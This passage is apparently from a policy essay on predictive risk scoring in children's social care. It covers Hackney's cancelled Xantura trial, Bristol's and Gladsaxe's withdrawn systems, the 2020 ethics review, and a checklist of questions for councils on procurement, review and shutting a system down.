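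For several years Hackney Council disclosed little about its profiling of families. It said in 2015 that it did not tell families about the profiling because doing so could prejudice the process. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* reports that in autumn 2018 the council also refused to name the data behind the alerts, because Xantura, the data firm, considered that information commercially sensitive. Xantura dropped its objection that December. The inputs turned out to include domestic abuse, truancy, school exclusions, youth offending and earlier referrals to social care.

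Hackney council had paid Xantura £361,400, of which £91,400 came from an innovation fund run by London's councils. It was unclear in 2018 whether all the payments were for this system. A council manager had argued that the system could pay for itself by keeping a few children out of care, which he said cost around £50,000 per child per year. At that rate, the council would have needed to prevent about seven years of care in total to recover the full £361,400.

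The system identified seven children who would benefit from early help and whom the council did not already know about, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). The cost was about £52,000 for each of these children. Earlier, 80% of the alerts had been judged valid, which is consistent with finding only seven new children if staff already knew about most of the families.

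Hackney's staff did not act on the alerts during the trial. This was sensible because it let the council compare the alerts with its ordinary work without putting families at risk, but it also meant the trial could not show whether alerts led to better help. Hackney ended the trial in 2019, saying it had not realised the expected benefits. The data were more limited than the council had hoped, and their quality varied too much to justify further spending.

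Xantura's chief executive had by then described a different approach that would share data only about families who showed signs of distress and already had a professional working with them. This is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but it would not find families nobody knew about, which had been the system's main selling point.

### Why public bodies cancel systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61, five of them in child protection. Most had several recorded reasons:

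| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

Half of the 61 systems had already been in use when they were stopped. We can't tell from these counts how often systems fail, because nobody knows how many exist. Gillies, Gardner and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no central record of which English councils link and analyse family data. The sample is also skewed towards cases that attracted attention. If Bristol's models had been shut down a few years earlier, the researchers could easily have missed them.

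Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, planned a child protection system that would score families by adding up points for problems in their records. Mental illness was reportedly worth 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment 1,000 and unemployment 500. The municipality needed new legal powers to combine the records, and in 2018 the Danish government proposed extending the idea to other areas. After strong public criticism, ministers shelved the plan the same year.

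The three withdrawals had different causes:

| | Bristol's exploitation models | Hackney | Gladsaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The main cause, after the police dropped the council's data | A stated reason | Not a prominent reason |
| No measured benefit | Staff lost trust, and reviewers could not test the models | The main stated reason | The plan stopped before anyone could measure a benefit |
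| Legal doubt | The council says the data protection regulator confirmed that it complied | Critics objected that families had not been told | Needed new powers |
| Public opposition | Criticism from 2018, but the call to shut the system down came after the models closed | Local criticism, which the council did not give as a reason | The main cause |

Opposition stopped the Danish plan before it could harm anyone, so nobody learned whether the scores were accurate. In England, the councils used their systems for years before concluding that they did not work well enough. Public criticism there produced most of the evidence that other councils can now learn from.

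Suppliers can make it harder for public bodies to stop using a system, or to know when they should. Redden and colleagues describe an earlier risk score in Los Angeles that the county rejected because it could not see how the variables affected families' scores. In Indiana, an automated welfare system wrongly denied thousands of people benefits. The company still expected the state to honour its contract, and the two sued each other.

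### The 2020 ethics review and families' views

A few months after Hackney stopped, Leslie and colleagues published their ethics review of machine learning in children's social care. They separated two questions that councils tend to treat as one: whether to use such a model at all and how to build one responsibly.

For use to be justified, they want a model to support fair and improving social care, to strengthen families, and to be transparent, with people who are accountable for it. Staff have to keep making considered judgements of their own. The authors also name three circumstances that could rule a model out however well its developers built it:

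- Austerity. A council that is cutting services may end up using the score to ration what is left.
- Lack of readiness. Records may be too poor, managers may be unable to check the model, or staff and families may not understand it.
- Inequality. If poverty and discrimination have shaped the records, a model can direct more scrutiny at the same families.

By these standards, Hackney's data were not ready, and Bristol's staff did not understand where the numbers came from. The first condition is now the hardest for any English council to meet because spending on early intervention has fallen so much.

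The review also recommends national rules on responsible use, "consent-based" ways of designing and buying models, and more attention to families' strengths. Bristol's team decided against asking for consent, arguing that the council had to keep the records anyway and that asking would give families a false impression of choice. That argument justifies keeping the records but not using them to score families. The council could have used the records for casework and let families opt out of the scoring. It later added a way to opt out of the database to its tax letters.

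The charity Family Rights Group helped to arrange a workshop for the review, attended by ten people with experience of children's social care. The review credits them with grounding the work in social work practice. A group of ten can point out problems that a developer would miss, but it is too small to show how widely families share a view. A screening tool would also score many parents who have never met a social worker, and whose views may differ.

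Davies summarised what Bristol residents told his team as "We don't mind you using it to support us", as long as the council did not use it against them. That condition is hard to meet when a score goes to both a youth worker and the police. Some parents already avoid services they think will link and analyse their records. If enough of them do, the data will become less complete and some children will lose help unrelated to the score.

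The Bristol Cable describes a mother, whom it calls Naila, who tried to find out what the council held on her 14-year-old son. After a man assaulted him outside his school, the police referred him to social services as being at risk of exploitation. The council asked for a letter of consent from the boy, sent from his school email account. Naila eventually received some information about the incident, but nothing showing what the city's data systems held on him. There is no evidence that a score led to the referral, which came long after the exploitation models had closed. Her failure to find out, despite her determination and a journalist's help, suggests that the right to see a child's data is of little use in practice.

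### Continue under conditions, or stop altogether

The most encouraging evidence for continuing to use these systems comes from Los Angeles. In *Emerging Insights*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, the researchers Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein described a tool they had developed for open investigations. A supervisor in Los Angeles may oversee 20 to 40 investigations at once. Each night the model checks the new ones and emails the supervisor about the highest-risk cases, roughly one in ten, so that the workers on those cases get more support.

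Three of the county's 19 offices received the alerts. The researchers compared high-risk cases in those offices with similar ones in the other 16, where the model produced scores but nobody saw them. Deaths and near-deaths were more than 20% lower in the offices with alerts.

If this result holds up, it matters more than any AUC because it measures harm to children. But the speakers developed the tool, and they did not say how the county chose the three offices or give a margin of error. Deaths and near-deaths are rare, so a few cases could change the result greatly. The county has nevertheless started to extend the tool to other offices.

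It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the score. One supervisor said the tool showed in one click what had previously taken 41 clicks. Bristol's staff also valued the quick view of a family's history but distrusted the predictions. A council could test whether the score adds anything by giving every supervisor the history and only half of them the alert. If both groups did equally well, the council could drop the score and keep the history.

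In 2020 the Association of Directors of Children's Services and the Department for Education both thought prediction was worth exploring further. Social workers were less supportive. The What Works study polled 129 of them, and Community Care reports that only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families for early help. Just over a third thought nobody should use such tools.

People who oppose all such tools have several objections, and better accuracy would answer only some of them. Rights for Children's *No consent* objects that governments profile families without their consent. The British Association of Social Workers told Community Care that good practice depends on relationships, which data cannot replace. Redden and colleagues argue that the public should be able to ban some uses, as several American cities did with facial recognition.

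These objections are very strong against secretly screening a whole city for signs of abuse, because most of the families are under no suspicion, a wrong flag can do serious damage, and nobody can contest a score they do not know about. They are weaker against the Los Angeles design, where an investigation is already under way and the alert brings extra supervision, and weaker still against an openly explained NEET score that leads to an offer of mentoring. A complete ban would prevent the worst uses but also stop councils from testing the better ones. A council that wants to continue should accept that it and its supplier bear the burden of proof.

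### Questions for a council to answer

Before buying or building a system:

- What will staff do for a flagged child that they do not do now, and is there money for it?
- In a silent trial on recent cases, how many children did the system find whom staff had missed? How does that compare with a simple rule?
- Will the supplier let the council and independent reviewers inspect the variables, weights, code and test results, and let the council publish them?
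- Can the council leave the contract without penalty if the system misses an agreed standard?
- Have the families it would affect helped to decide whether to have it at all? UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers* distinguishes this kind of co-design from merely informing or consulting people.

At each review, which should happen at least once a year and whenever a data source changes:

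- What are the recall, precision and share of children flagged, overall and for each group? The council should publish these figures and the date of the test.
- Did the test use later cases, or the same children who trained the model?
- Do staff read the scores, and how often does a score change what they do?
- Could a new analyst rebuild the model from the files the council holds?
- How many families asked to see or challenge a score, how long did they wait, and how many scores changed?

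The council should tell families that a risk score exists and name someone who can explain it. A parent should normally be able to ask about a score on behalf of a younger child, with safeguards where disclosure could put the child in danger. If a family disputes a fact behind the score, staff should stop using the score while they check the fact, then correct any error in the original record and every copy.

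Before stopping:

- What evidence led to the decision, and when will the council publish it?
- Which children had low scores that may have delayed help, and who will look at their cases again?
- Which decisions relied on high scores, and will the council tell the families?
- Will staff keep any useful part of the system, such as a quick view of a family's history?
- Who holds old scores, and when will they delete them?

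Turning off a model does not remove its scores, which can remain in police lists, school files and case notes. In its early days, Insight Bristol sent staff weekly spreadsheets and found that people were passing around old ones. Bristol's privacy notice allows the council to keep information for up to 75 years. Families can ask the council to remove their data, but it may refuse if it considers the information relevant to safeguarding.

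When a council closes a model, it should immediately remove the scores from every working system and require its partners and supplier to do the same. It should keep one locked copy, with the code and a log of who saw each score, for a fixed period that it announces in advance, because families might need the scores to show that the system harmed them. Once families have had time to complain and reviewers have finished, the council should delete the scores and confirm publicly that it has done so.
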